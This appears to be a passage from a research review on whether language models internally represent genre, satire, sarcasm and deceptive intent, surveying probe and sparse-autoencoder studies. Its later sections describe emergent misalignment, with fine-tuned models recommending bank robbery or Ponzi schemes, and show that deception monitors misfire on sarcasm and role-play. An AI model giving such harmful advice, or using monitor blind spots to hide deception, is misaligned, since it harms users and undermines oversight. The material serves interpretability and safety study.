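Natural pretraining is closest to the top row of the table. Some pages name their publisher or author in the text, but many don't, and the filters that clean web data remove boilerplate, which may include a site's name. A model therefore gets plenty of practice at inferring the source from the writing. It gets much less help in learning which sources are reliable. As *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out, models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. Satirical and serious reports of the same event will usually appear far apart in training,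 so the model can connect them only through what it has stored in its parameters.

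## Probing experiments on genre and register

If training rewards a model for recognising a text's genre, a probe should be able to find that genre in the model's activations. Researchers have rarely tested this. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) notes that most probing studies look for grammar, word structure and meaning. The most direct test of genre is by Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, whose random-parameter control was mentioned earlier.

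### Genre in the activations of Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used two collections of text. For the first, they wrote 68 open-ended prompts and had Mistral-7B-Instruct generate similar ones, for a total of 669. The prompts included requests for a story about someone who builds a machine that predicts the future and for a C++ class that represents a geometric shape. The same model then answered the prompts in up to 500 tokens each. GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. Human reviewers removed the chunks with wrong labels. The reported total is 3,914 chunks, but the five categories add up to only 3,238, perhaps because the total includes chunks that fitted no category or that the reviewers removed.

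The second collection came from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which contains nearly 50,000 web pages. Its compilers found the pages through semi-random Google searches, and four people classified each page. The researchers merged CORE's many narrow categories into eight: news report (6,992 texts), informational (5,917), opinion (4,594), sports report (1,975), personal blog (1,849), persuasion (950), discussion (832) and instructional (214).

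They ran all the texts through Mistral-7B and averaged the activations over the tokens to get one vector per layer for each text. They then trained a range of standard classifiers on these vectors with default settings, using 80% of the texts for training and 20% for testing.

They scored the probes by *macro F1*. For a single category, precision P is the share of the texts given that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of the deserving texts that the probe finds. The two combine into

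F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the plain average of this score over all categories. The 214 instructional texts in CORE therefore count for as much as the 6,992 news reports. A probe that called every CORE text a news report would be right 30% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.06, because it would score 0.46 on news and zero on the other seven categories.

The best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on the generated text and 0.71 on CORE. On both datasets, probes on the trained model scored higher than those on the copy with random parameters, and the scores rose with depth. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lower score on CORE to its larger number of categories and their similarity. When they mapped the texts with a separate embedding model, the generated categories formed loose clusters, while the CORE categories overlapped heavily.

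I find the rise in probe scores with depth more informative than the top scores. In the earliest layers, an average over tokens mostly reflects which words the text contains, because the model has not yet combined much information across positions. Higher scores in later layers suggest that context adds information, which could be about genre but could also be a clearer representation of the topic.

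### What 0.98 and 0.71 leave open

The generated text makes the task easy. A model asked for a tale opens with "Once upon a time", and C++ code is full of braces and semicolons. A classifier given only the words, not the model's activations, might also come close to 0.98. The study doesn't include such a words-only baseline, and the random-parameter control can't replace one, because a topic detector would pass that control too.

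There may also be leakage between training and test texts. The tale about the prediction machine yielded four narrative chunks and one explanatory chunk, all about an inventor named Archimedes. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues don't say whether they kept chunks of the same text together when they split the data. If they didn't, a probe could label some test chunks based on the story's content rather than its genre.

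The explanatory chunk from that tale describes how Archimedes assembled his machine from gears and pendulums. It reads like an explanation, but it is part of a story, so nobody is claiming that the machine existed. Even a perfect probe for this label would therefore detect a manner of writing, not the evidential norms that make people trust an explainer.

The earlier study *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar* (Laippala, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) trained linear classifiers to sort about 25,000 CORE pages into 26 categories. Word counts alone gave an F1 of 70.8%, grammatical tags alone 59.9%, and the two together 74.5%.

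The 70.8% and the 0.71 are close in value but measure different things. Laippala and colleagues weighted large categories more heavily and kept only pages on which at least three of the four annotators agreed. Both choices probably made high scores easier to reach, but they also had 26 categories to separate instead of eight. The comparison shows that vocabulary could account for much of the probe's success, though it doesn't rule out that Mistral's activations add something.

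Some of that vocabulary is plainly about topic. Laippala and colleagues retrained their best classifier 100 times on different parts of the corpus and recorded the 50 features that counted most towards each category. For news, the past tense was on the list every time, which makes sense for a genre that reports events. But "uk" was on it 84 times and "argentina" 78 times, and these words reflect the topics the news covered.

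A score of 0.71 isn't necessarily poor, because people also disagree about these categories. In *Beyond the English Web* (2021), annotators applied the CORE scheme to web pages, and their agreement before discussion, measured in F1, was 78% for French and 84% for Swedish.

More importantly for this question, none of the 26 categories is satire. Annotators would have had to label an Onion article as something else, perhaps news or a short story. Scientific explanation has no category either. Research articles and encyclopedia articles presumably went into the "informational" group, along with descriptions of people and things. The CORE result therefore shows that a probe can distinguish news from informational text to some extent, but the experiment did not test satire.

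### Surface cues that separate satire from news

Satire detection researchers had been working on that distinction for years, mostly without looking inside a model. Their systems from 2020 and 2021 are small by current standards, and their scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do. The systems are still useful because they show that many clues to satire are on the surface of the text, where any probe could pick them up.

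Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained two small language models, one on 67,512 true news articles and the other on 6,358 satirical ones. They then measured each model's loss on the sentences of a new article, where a higher loss means a worse prediction. The model trained on true news predicted true news much better than the other model did. For example, a sentence about a late Manchester United goal had a loss of 5.9 under the true-news model and 7.9 under the satire model. Both models predicted satire poorly, with losses of 6.6 and 6.5 on a line about a man whose job is to rake the ocean waves flat.

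A simple classifier used nine statistics for each article: the number of sentences, plus the mean, median, variance and range of the losses under each of two language models. It was trained on satire from The Onion and The Spoof and reached an F1 of 90.2 on a test set whose satire came from three other sites. The number of sentences alone accounted for 2.7 of those points. Each language model had learned only the patterns of one collection of text, so neither needed to represent satire as such.

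Two further studies trained and tested on different outlets. For *FreSaDa*, Ionescu and Chifu (2021) collected 11,570 French articles from two satirical and two regular news sites, then trained on one pair of sites and tested on the other. For *SaRoCo*, Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu (2021) did the same with 55,608 Romanian articles. They also drew satire and news from the same years and the same six broad topics. They replaced all names with a placeholder because satirical sites often mock the same few politicians.

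| Test texts | Accuracy from characters alone | Accuracy with a BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|
| French articles | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| French headlines | 73.9% | 67.1% |
| Romanian articles | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Romanian headlines | 65.0% | 68.0% |

The French study includes what this report would call a linear probe, presented there as a baseline for a new dataset. The study averaged the output vectors of CamemBERT, a French language model, over each article's tokens and fitted a linear classifier to the averages, without training CamemBERT further. So satire and journalism are linearly separable in the activations of at least one language model, and the separation carries over to new outlets. On full articles, the probe scored 5.3 points higher than a classifier based on short character sequences, but on headlines it scored 6.7 points lower.

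It is still unclear what the probe detected. The researchers did not match the satirical and regular articles by topic, and the regular sites covered more international events. The training data included only one satirical and one regular site, so many differences between the two sites could be mistaken for differences between genres. The most informative character sequences came from precise expressions in the regular news, such as weekdays, months and "millions", and from vaguer ones in the satire, such as "several".

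The much lower Romanian scores fit the idea that the higher scores depended partly on topics and names, but the languages, outlets and models also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this. The Romanian BERT model found only 52.5% of the satirical articles in the test set, even though the researchers had trained it further for the task. They found that their character-based network relied on slang, insults and popular sayings to identify satire, and on numbers and formal phrases to identify news. It seemed to make less use of irony and exaggeration. Ten Romanian readers who saw headlines with the names masked were right 87% of the time, so the headlines contained enough information to do much better than the models did.

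### Domains, slang and fiction

In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 10,000 sentences from five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, EU law, software manuals and translations of the Koran. They averaged each sentence's activations in the last layer and used an algorithm to sort the results into five clusters without source labels. With BERT, 87.7% of sentences landed in a cluster dominated by their own source, compared with 53.7% for word2vec, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context.

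The gap shows that context helps, but the five sources differ greatly in topic, and some of the algorithm's mistakes reflect this. It put a subtitle that mentions a virus with the medical documents, and it put "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" with the Koran. The clusters also reflected register. Personal pronouns and question marks are marks of conversation, and 61% of the 372 sentences wrongly placed in the subtitles cluster contained at least one of them, compared with 40% of all sentences.

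*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) offers a better control than random parameters alone. It describes probes that predict the labels of synthetic stories from the activations of a 35-million-parameter model, and compares them with probes on the same model with its attention removed. Without attention, a transformer processes each token separately, so this control is close to a words-only baseline. Simple averaging over tokens worked poorly in that study, while a learned weighting of the tokens worked best. The averages taken from Mistral may therefore understate how much information about genre its activations contain.

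A study of slang has the tightest control on vocabulary. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) gathered 8,621 sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian, each containing a word that has both a literal and a slang meaning. "Fire", for example, appears in a sentence about a blaze in London and in one that praises a movie. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT only at the ambiguous word, so the word itself could not reveal which meaning was intended.

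They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active more often on slang uses than on literal ones. Of the top 100 features in each language at layer 20, ten were common to all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven. Only one feature ranked in the top ten for precision, recall and F1. Of the uses it was active on, 96.6% were slang, but it was active on only 24% of the slang uses.

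Steering along the average of the ten features made the model's writing less formal in all nine languages tested, including six not used to find the features. In those six, formality on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.55 with the strongest steering towards formal language and 0.25 with the strongest steering towards informal language. GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings, which correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). This is evidence that the model can use the features, not just that an outside classifier can detect them.

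Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that using the same word doesn't control for other differences between sentences. A sentence in which a car looks "sick" differs from one about an ill person in meaning, topic and attitude as well as register. Even a perfect detector of informality would miss satire such as The Onion's rock article, which is written in the formal register of news.

No comparable study appears to have tested whether a probe can tell from a model's activations that a text is fiction. Such a probe would have to beat a very strong baseline based on surface features. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) describes classifiers that use only the frequencies of broad classes of words, such as verbs of perception and nouns for parts of the body. They separated contemporary fiction from non-fiction with an F1 of 0.973, and first-person novels from memoirs,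 which share a point of view but differ in whether the writer claims the events happened, with an F1 of 0.964.

There is some evidence that training on novels has a lasting effect on a model. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained one BERT model on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on the same amount of text, a quarter of it from novels. The second model correctly predicted 66% of hidden words in unseen novels, compared with 54% for the first. Training on novels also improved predictions of some words in Wikipedia articles, including "she", "could" and "would". Fiction differs enough from other text that recognising it should help a model predict words, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model represents a text as fiction.

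### A test that holds the topic fixed

No published study seems to have compared satire, news and scientific explanation in a model's activations while holding the topic fixed. If all the satire in a dataset is about politics, all the explanations are about physics and all the news reports are about football, a classifier could score 100% by identifying the topic, without any information about genre. Testing it on new outlets wouldn't expose the problem if the new satirical outlets also wrote about politics.

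Now suppose that every event appears in all three genres. One event might be a volcanic eruption that closes an airport. The satirical piece announces that the airport will charge passengers for the ash they breathe in. The news report gives the number of cancelled flights and quotes an airport official. The explanation describes how ash melts inside a jet engine. A classifier that responds only to the topic has to give all three texts the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores one third, the same as chance.

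A test along these lines might go as follows:

1. Collect 300 events from politics, science, sport and business, with one satirical piece, one news report and one explanation of each, which makes 900 texts.
2. Use 240 events (720 texts) for training and the other 60 (180 texts) for testing, and keep all three texts about an event on the same side.
3. Take the test texts from outlets that supplied none of the training texts.
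4. Remove outlet names, bylines and datelines, and cut all the texts to the same length.
5. Train a probe on the activations and a words-only classifier on the same 720 texts, and compare their scores on the 180 test texts.

Random guessing would get 60 of the 180 texts right on average, and rarely more than about 73. The probe should be compared with the words-only classifier, which will probably score well above chance because of cues like those in the Romanian articles. If the classifier scored 75% and the probe 77%, we would have little reason to think that the activations reveal more than the vocabulary does. If the classifier scored 55% and the probe 85%, the probe would get 54 more texts right, and vocabulary would be a much less plausible explanation for its accuracy.

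Even then, some of the gap could come from knowledge of individual words. The model learned in pretraining that "senator" is similar to "minister", but "senator" may not appear in a classifier's 720 training texts. Researchers can check this by training the same probe on the average of the word vectors that enter the model's first layer, before the model adds any context. This baseline serves the same purpose as word2vec in Aharoni and Goldberg's comparison.

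Researchers should also repeat the test with different outlets held out, because a result from a single set could easily be several points too high or too low. Rogoz and colleagues' BERT model scored 82.4% on one set of unseen outlets and 73.0% on a separate set.

Suitable texts are hard to find because few events get a satirical piece, a report and a scientific explanation. Researchers could ask a language model to write the missing versions, but the test would then again use text written to order, with its stereotyped openings. It would be better to pay people to write from a list of facts, with each writer producing all three versions of an event. Each writer's personal style would then appear equally in all three genres and couldn't reveal which was which. The topics would still not match perfectly, because an explanation of the eruption will always cover engines more than stranded passengers.

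The writers could also produce some texts whose register is unusual for their genre, such as deadpan satire with precise figures and no slang, and accurate news reports in a chatty style. A probe that relied on slang and vagueness would mislabel these texts, so one that labelled them correctly would have to be using something other than register, plausibly the writer's intent.

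## Sparse features and probes for satire, sarcasm and rhetorical intent

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled texts, so they can show whether a model has formed something like a category of satire even if researchers haven't defined one. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually label a feature from its *top-activating examples*, the passages in a large collection of text where it is most active. They can also compute which next words the feature makes more likely. They then test the label by steering the model. For example, adding a supposed sarcasm feature should make the model write sarcastically.

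Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, has a small example from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It is feature 4935 of 24,576 at layer 8. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "words related to satire, humor, sarcasm, and irony", and GPT-4o mini described it as "elements of satire and humor in discussions or critiques". The words the feature promotes most strongly include "rhetorical", "mockery", "journalistic", "understatement" and "irony".

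Critics use these words to write about satire, but satirists mostly avoid them because announcing the irony spoils the joke. The feature might therefore be active on a serious review of a satirical novel and inactive on the novel itself. It is active on 1.154% of tokens, which suggests that it also covers a good deal of ordinary commentary.

To find out whether a feature represents satirical text or words about satire, one could run the model on an Onion article, a news report, a review of a satirical novel and a review of a romance. A feature for satirical text should be active only on the Onion article, and a feature for words about satire only on the review of the satirical novel. Only a feature for satirical text is much use for deciding whether to believe what a text says.

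### Satire latents and emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

The best-studied satire features come from research on *emergent misalignment*, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

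In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

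To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. Each latent's number is its place in this ranking.
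3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They labelled these ten from their top-activating passages in web text and chat logs.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent, and the next three all concerned sarcasm or satire:

| Latent | Label | Typical top-activating web text |
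|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Quotations from morally dubious people |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | A mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | A report on a politician's sarcastic article |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks in comic dialogue |

The web passages for latent #89 are satire, such as yoga instructions that tell the reader to land on the neck. Those for latent #31 are mostly earnest prose about somebody else's sarcasm, including a football report on a coach's interviews. In chat logs, though, #31 was most active on requests for sarcastic writing, including one for a piece in the style of The Onion, and on the replies. So the same latent can respond both to satire and to descriptions of it.

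Adding latent #31 to the original model's activations increased its factual errors. Adding the toxic persona latent made it recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase its factual errors. Satirical or absurd answers were most sensitive to latent #55. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment, which is further evidence that these latents causally affect behaviour.

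The fine-tuned models fit this pattern to some extent. Those trained on obviously wrong advice, which was often cartoonish, had more activity in #31 and #55 and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to have more activity in a latent for understatement. Wang and colleagues call the link between particular latents and behaviours suggestive, and the comparison for #55 used only one training run per dataset.

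The grading makes the results harder to interpret. The grader, another language model, had a separate category for obviously satirical or absurd answers, which did not count as misaligned. But it was told not to use this category for harmful answers, even if the steered model seemed to be joking. A dark joke about robbing a bank could therefore count as misaligned. The score measures harmful content, not whether the steered model was writing as a villain or as a comedian.

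The satire latents also appeared less effective than the toxic persona latent at detecting bad fine-tuning data, although they changed smoothly with the share of bad data. The toxic persona latent became more active when as little as 5% of the data was bad, before the misalignment test detected anything.

### Sarcasm features in four open models

GPT-4o's weights and this autoencoder are not public, so it matters whether similar features appear in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for them in two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies filters out changes caused by the subject matter alone.

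In all four models, the bad advice amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions). It suppressed features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

Filters had removed overtly harmful answers from the training data, so the remaining answers were nothing like the cartoonish advice in part of the OpenAI study. Even so, a "sarcastic praise" feature in Gemma 2 was among the five most amplified features in every field. Resemblance to open satire probably can't explain that.

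Of the 126 features that the researchers selected for steering, 25 made a model misaligned while its answers stayed coherent. At least one in each model was for sarcasm or parody:

| Model | Sarcasm or parody feature | Misaligned answers when added | With the model's top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic aside generator | 11.3% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 35% |
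| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Irreverent parody voice | 9.2% | 25% |

A feature for deceptive entrapment in Gemma 2 reached 7.1%. The most powerful feature overall was for jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil assistant. How much fine-tuning had amplified a feature did not predict how well it steered the model, so the prominence of sarcastic praise in Gemma 2 doesn't mean it is the main cause of that model's misalignment.

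The effects are small, but they don't result from just any disturbance to the model. The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, from the same pool of amplified features. The best rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones.

The exact percentages deserve less trust because they depend on how answers are graded. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, then graded the same answers in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the grading and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

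Subtracting a sarcasm feature could also make a misaligned model less misaligned. In the Qwen model trained on bad legal advice, subtracting a feature for exaggerated sarcastic praise reduced misaligned answers from 21.3% to 5.0%, the largest reduction from any misalignment-inducing feature tested on that model. Subtracting the corresponding feature in Gemma 3 reduced the rate only from 25.4% to 21.3%.

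Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, for those with the highest average activation of each feature, to see what sort of text the features come from. The top documents for villainy and domination features were concentrated on a few topics. Those for sarcasm features varied widely in topic and genre but shared irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top documents.

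This is useful evidence that the feature isn't just detecting topic, the confounder that causes the most trouble for genre probes. A feature that detected politics would have returned mostly political documents. But the search can't show that these documents taught the models sarcasm, because the models' training data is secret and the researchers searched a public collection instead.

Fine-tuning directly on such documents caused little misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on lightly cleaned documents associated with three of the features, none of them a sarcasm feature. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in the run that reached this figure, 32% were incoherent. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the documents. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. Pairs based on random documents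 had a weaker effect. The content therefore mattered, but it apparently had to take the form of an assistant's answer, or at least be phrased by a model.

### How a satire feature can produce bad advice

The persona hypothesis offers a natural explanation. In pretraining, a model has to work out what sort of writer produced a text, and a writer who confidently tells people never to see a doctor is often joking. Suppose, as an invented example, that one advice article in 1,000 is satirical. Satirists include this line in 20% of their articles and sincere advisers in 0.01%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an article with the line is satire:

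P(satire | line) = (0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

Satire is very unlikely at first, but after one absurd sentence it becomes the most likely explanation. If we fine-tune the model to give absurd health advice, strengthening its satirist persona is an efficient way to make those answers more likely. Satirists also write absurd things about money and politics, so the change spreads to other subjects.

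Wang and colleagues propose this kind of mechanism for misaligned personas in general, and they tested part of it on the toxic persona latent. Adding that latent to the original model, without any training, lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice would therefore favor activating the latent. They did not report the same test for the satire latents.

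The subtly harmful data used to train the open models fits this explanation less well, because a satirist isn't the obvious author of a plausible but dangerous answer about medication. Perhaps some of these features represent something broader than satire, such as saying the opposite of what a sensible person would recommend. Latent #89 was also active in a chat where the user had set up a game of opposite answers and the assistant described a bad password. Another of OpenAI's ten latents, #340, was for sarcastic descriptions of "what not to do". Such a feature would be as useful for producing bad advice as for producing satire.

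When researchers activate a satire feature while a model answers a question, the model produces more of the content a satirist might write, and a user who asked in earnest may get no sign of a joke. People who recognise satire discount what it asserts, but the active feature doesn't make the model discount the text. It therefore matters where the feature is active. Activity on the tokens of a quoted article may be a warning about the source, while activity on the model's own answer to a medical question is a warning about the answer.

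Both studies steered what models write. Researchers could test whether these features also affect how a model evaluates what it reads by giving it the rock article, subtracting the satire features on the article's tokens only, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to repeat the advice.

### Rhetorical questions have more than one direction

Rhetorical questions are a simpler case of communicative intent. "Who would ever agree with this?" is phrased as a request for information, but the writer is making a criticism. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained linear probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

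The study used two human-labelled datasets. One has 4,997 questions from Twitter, 2,332 of them rhetorical, each with the preceding tweet. The other has 971 questions from Reddit, 609 of them rhetorical, each in its surrounding paragraph. The probes read the activations at the last token, which gave steadier results than an average over all tokens. The score was again the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random rhetorical question above a random genuine one.

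Trained probes scored about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other still scored between 0.7 and 0.8, which looks like good evidence that the Twitter and Reddit probes detect the same property.

The directions themselves were quite different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The two probes also disagreed about which questions were the most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues took the top 20% according to each probe, sets A and B, and measured their overlap as

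J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between the two lists was often below 0.2. At 0.2, the lists share a third of their members, while two random lists would share a fifth, for an overlap of 0.11. So the probes barely agreed on the clearest examples of rhetorical questions. They agreed somewhat better on the least rhetorical questions, with an overlap of 0.3 to 0.4.

The top-ranked Reddit paragraphs help to explain the disagreement. The direction learned from Reddit tended to rank long arguments linked by rhetorical questions highly, such as a critique of human self-importance that asks "Who but us cares?", while the direction learned from Twitter tended to rank short outbursts and incredulously phrased questions highly. The Twitter direction's second-ranked paragraph was about a dispute over visitation rights, and the annotators had labelled its question as a genuine request for information.

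The Reddit direction may partly measure length. The 1% of paragraphs that scored highest on it averaged 189 tokens, while the whole dataset averaged 58.5. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because the Reddit training set had only 384 examples. Even on the same Reddit data, a trained probe and the difference between the two class averages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

Yao and colleagues conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues. GPT-4o has separate latents for mock advice, reported sarcasm and sarcastic dialogue, which suggests the same could be true of satire. A satire probe that is trained on one outlet and works on another may therefore detect only the kind of satire that both publish. It would be worth checking which articles the probe ranks highest, as well as its overall score.

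### Steering towards irony and sarcasm

If a model has a direction for irony, adding it should make the model's writing more ironic. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested this for irony, sarcasm, metaphor and idiom with four models and six languages. To get a direction for each figure of speech in each language, they subtracted the average activation on literal image captions from the average on figurative examples. They then prompted the model to continue a new literal caption, using a prompt that didn't mention style, and added the direction at every prompt token.

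The steering vector was about as large as the model's typical activations, so adding any vector of that size might have changed the writing. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same size at the same layer. For English continuations from Qwen3-8B, the intended figure of speech appeared in 10.2% of outputs without steering, 13.8% with a random vector and 21.9% with the steering vector. Nearly a third of the gain could therefore have come from adding any vector that large. Averaged over the figures of speech, the steering vector did better than both no steering and random vectors in all 24 combinations of model and language.

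These averages hide large differences. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's outputs with the intended figure of speech, before and after steering:

| Language | Metaphor | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.2 → 64.8 | 0.2 → 2.8 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Chinese | 52.4 → 89.6 | 0.2 → 5.8 | 0.0 → 3.8 |
| Italian | 28.2 → 84.0 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
| German | 16.2 → 31.2 | 1.0 → 2.8 | not tested |
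| Spanish | 15.8 → 30.8 | 0.0 → 0.8 | not tested |
| Bengali | 3.2 → 2.8 | 0.6 → 5.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

With 500 prompts per language, the number of ironic outputs in English rose from one to 14. Across all four models, the gain was statistically significant in 88% of the tests for metaphor, 58% for irony and 38% for sarcasm.

The task may partly explain this, since sarcasm needs a target and a caption about a man on a bicycle offers little to mock. But irony also depends on a gap between the literal meaning and what the writer means, whereas metaphor and idiom can be visible in a single phrase. A direction computed from average activations may capture typical wording much better than it captures that gap.

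The directions also worked across languages. When Liu and colleagues applied a direction learned in one language to writing in another, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4% over 408 comparisons. The rate increased significantly in 233 of these and decreased significantly in six. An average of the directions from other languages worked at least as well as a language's own direction. This suggests that the models represent part of figurative language independently of any one language's expressions, although the gains were again largest for metaphor and smallest for sarcasm.

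### Deception probes on harmless falsehoods

Sarcastic writers and liars both write false statements, but sarcastic writers expect readers to recognize that the statements are false. A probe that detected the intent to deceive would have to distinguish sarcasm from lies. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B.

One probe, Instructed-Pairs, was trained on factual statements that the model had to make as either an honest or a deceptive person. It used activations from before the end of each statement, so that it couldn't simply detect whether the statement was true. The other, Roleplaying, was trained on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie.

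Gupta and colleagues wrote new prompts under which the model says false or lie-like things without trying to fool anyone:

- In the sarcasm test, it calls the Mona Lisa an "utterly-unknown masterpiece, yeah right".
- In a game of "wrong answers only", it explains that the Eiffel Tower supports a family of flamenco-dancing vines.
- As a medieval peasant, it reports that the human eye can see evil spirits.
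- As an alien newly arrived on Earth, it completes sentences about our planet.
- As an actor in rehearsal, it recites a student's excuse that a grandmother needed surgery.
- As a writing assistant or translator, it rewords a lie from a story or puts it into Spanish.

Every response counts as honest, so each one that a probe flags is a false alarm:

| Test | Instructed-Pairs probe | Roleplaying probe |
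|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | below 36% | below 36% |

The probe flagged 4% of the peasant's answers, as we would hope from a detector of intent, since the peasant is wrong but sincere. But it flagged at least 87% of the sarcastic answers, even though their tone makes clear that they aren't meant to be believed.

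The better results on other tests may have mundane causes. In the alien test, the example Gupta and colleagues give is that the largest country on Earth is Russia, which is true, so the probe may have had few falsehoods to detect. In the paraphrase and translation tests, the model surrounded the lie with harmless remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version". The researchers averaged the probe's score over the whole response, so these remarks may have lowered the average, whereas the recital consisted only of the lie.

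Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes react to role-play, false information or the general subject of deception, and not to the intent to deceive. They claim this only for the two probes and one model they tested. The false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold for flagging a response, so if real lies score higher than sarcasm, a stricter threshold could still separate them. But a monitor with the tested threshold would be unusable on comedy. Researchers have found related problems when they test truth probes on the beliefs of role-played characters.

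### The case for narrower probes

Fiction also causes false alarms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes of the Instructed-Pairs kind on Gemma 2 9B and noticed that the standard version flagged many innocuous responses in which the model was writing fiction, though they give no rate. They also cite earlier work on a lie detector that seemed to separate retrieving facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, which would produce this error.

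They propose replacing the general deception probe with narrower ones. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment, forgery and overt lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

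The standard probe averaged 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. The best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset, where the prompt pressures the model into contradicting facts it has learned, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best specialised probe scored 0.697 on that dataset.

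One case from that dataset suggests why. The prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model told the truth, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

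The figure of 0.797 is optimistic, because the researchers picked each winning probe by its score on the test data. They also ran a fairer test, using synthetic datasets for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. So knowing in advance which kind of deception to look for helps, but not reliably. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which deceptions they most need to catch and build probes for those.

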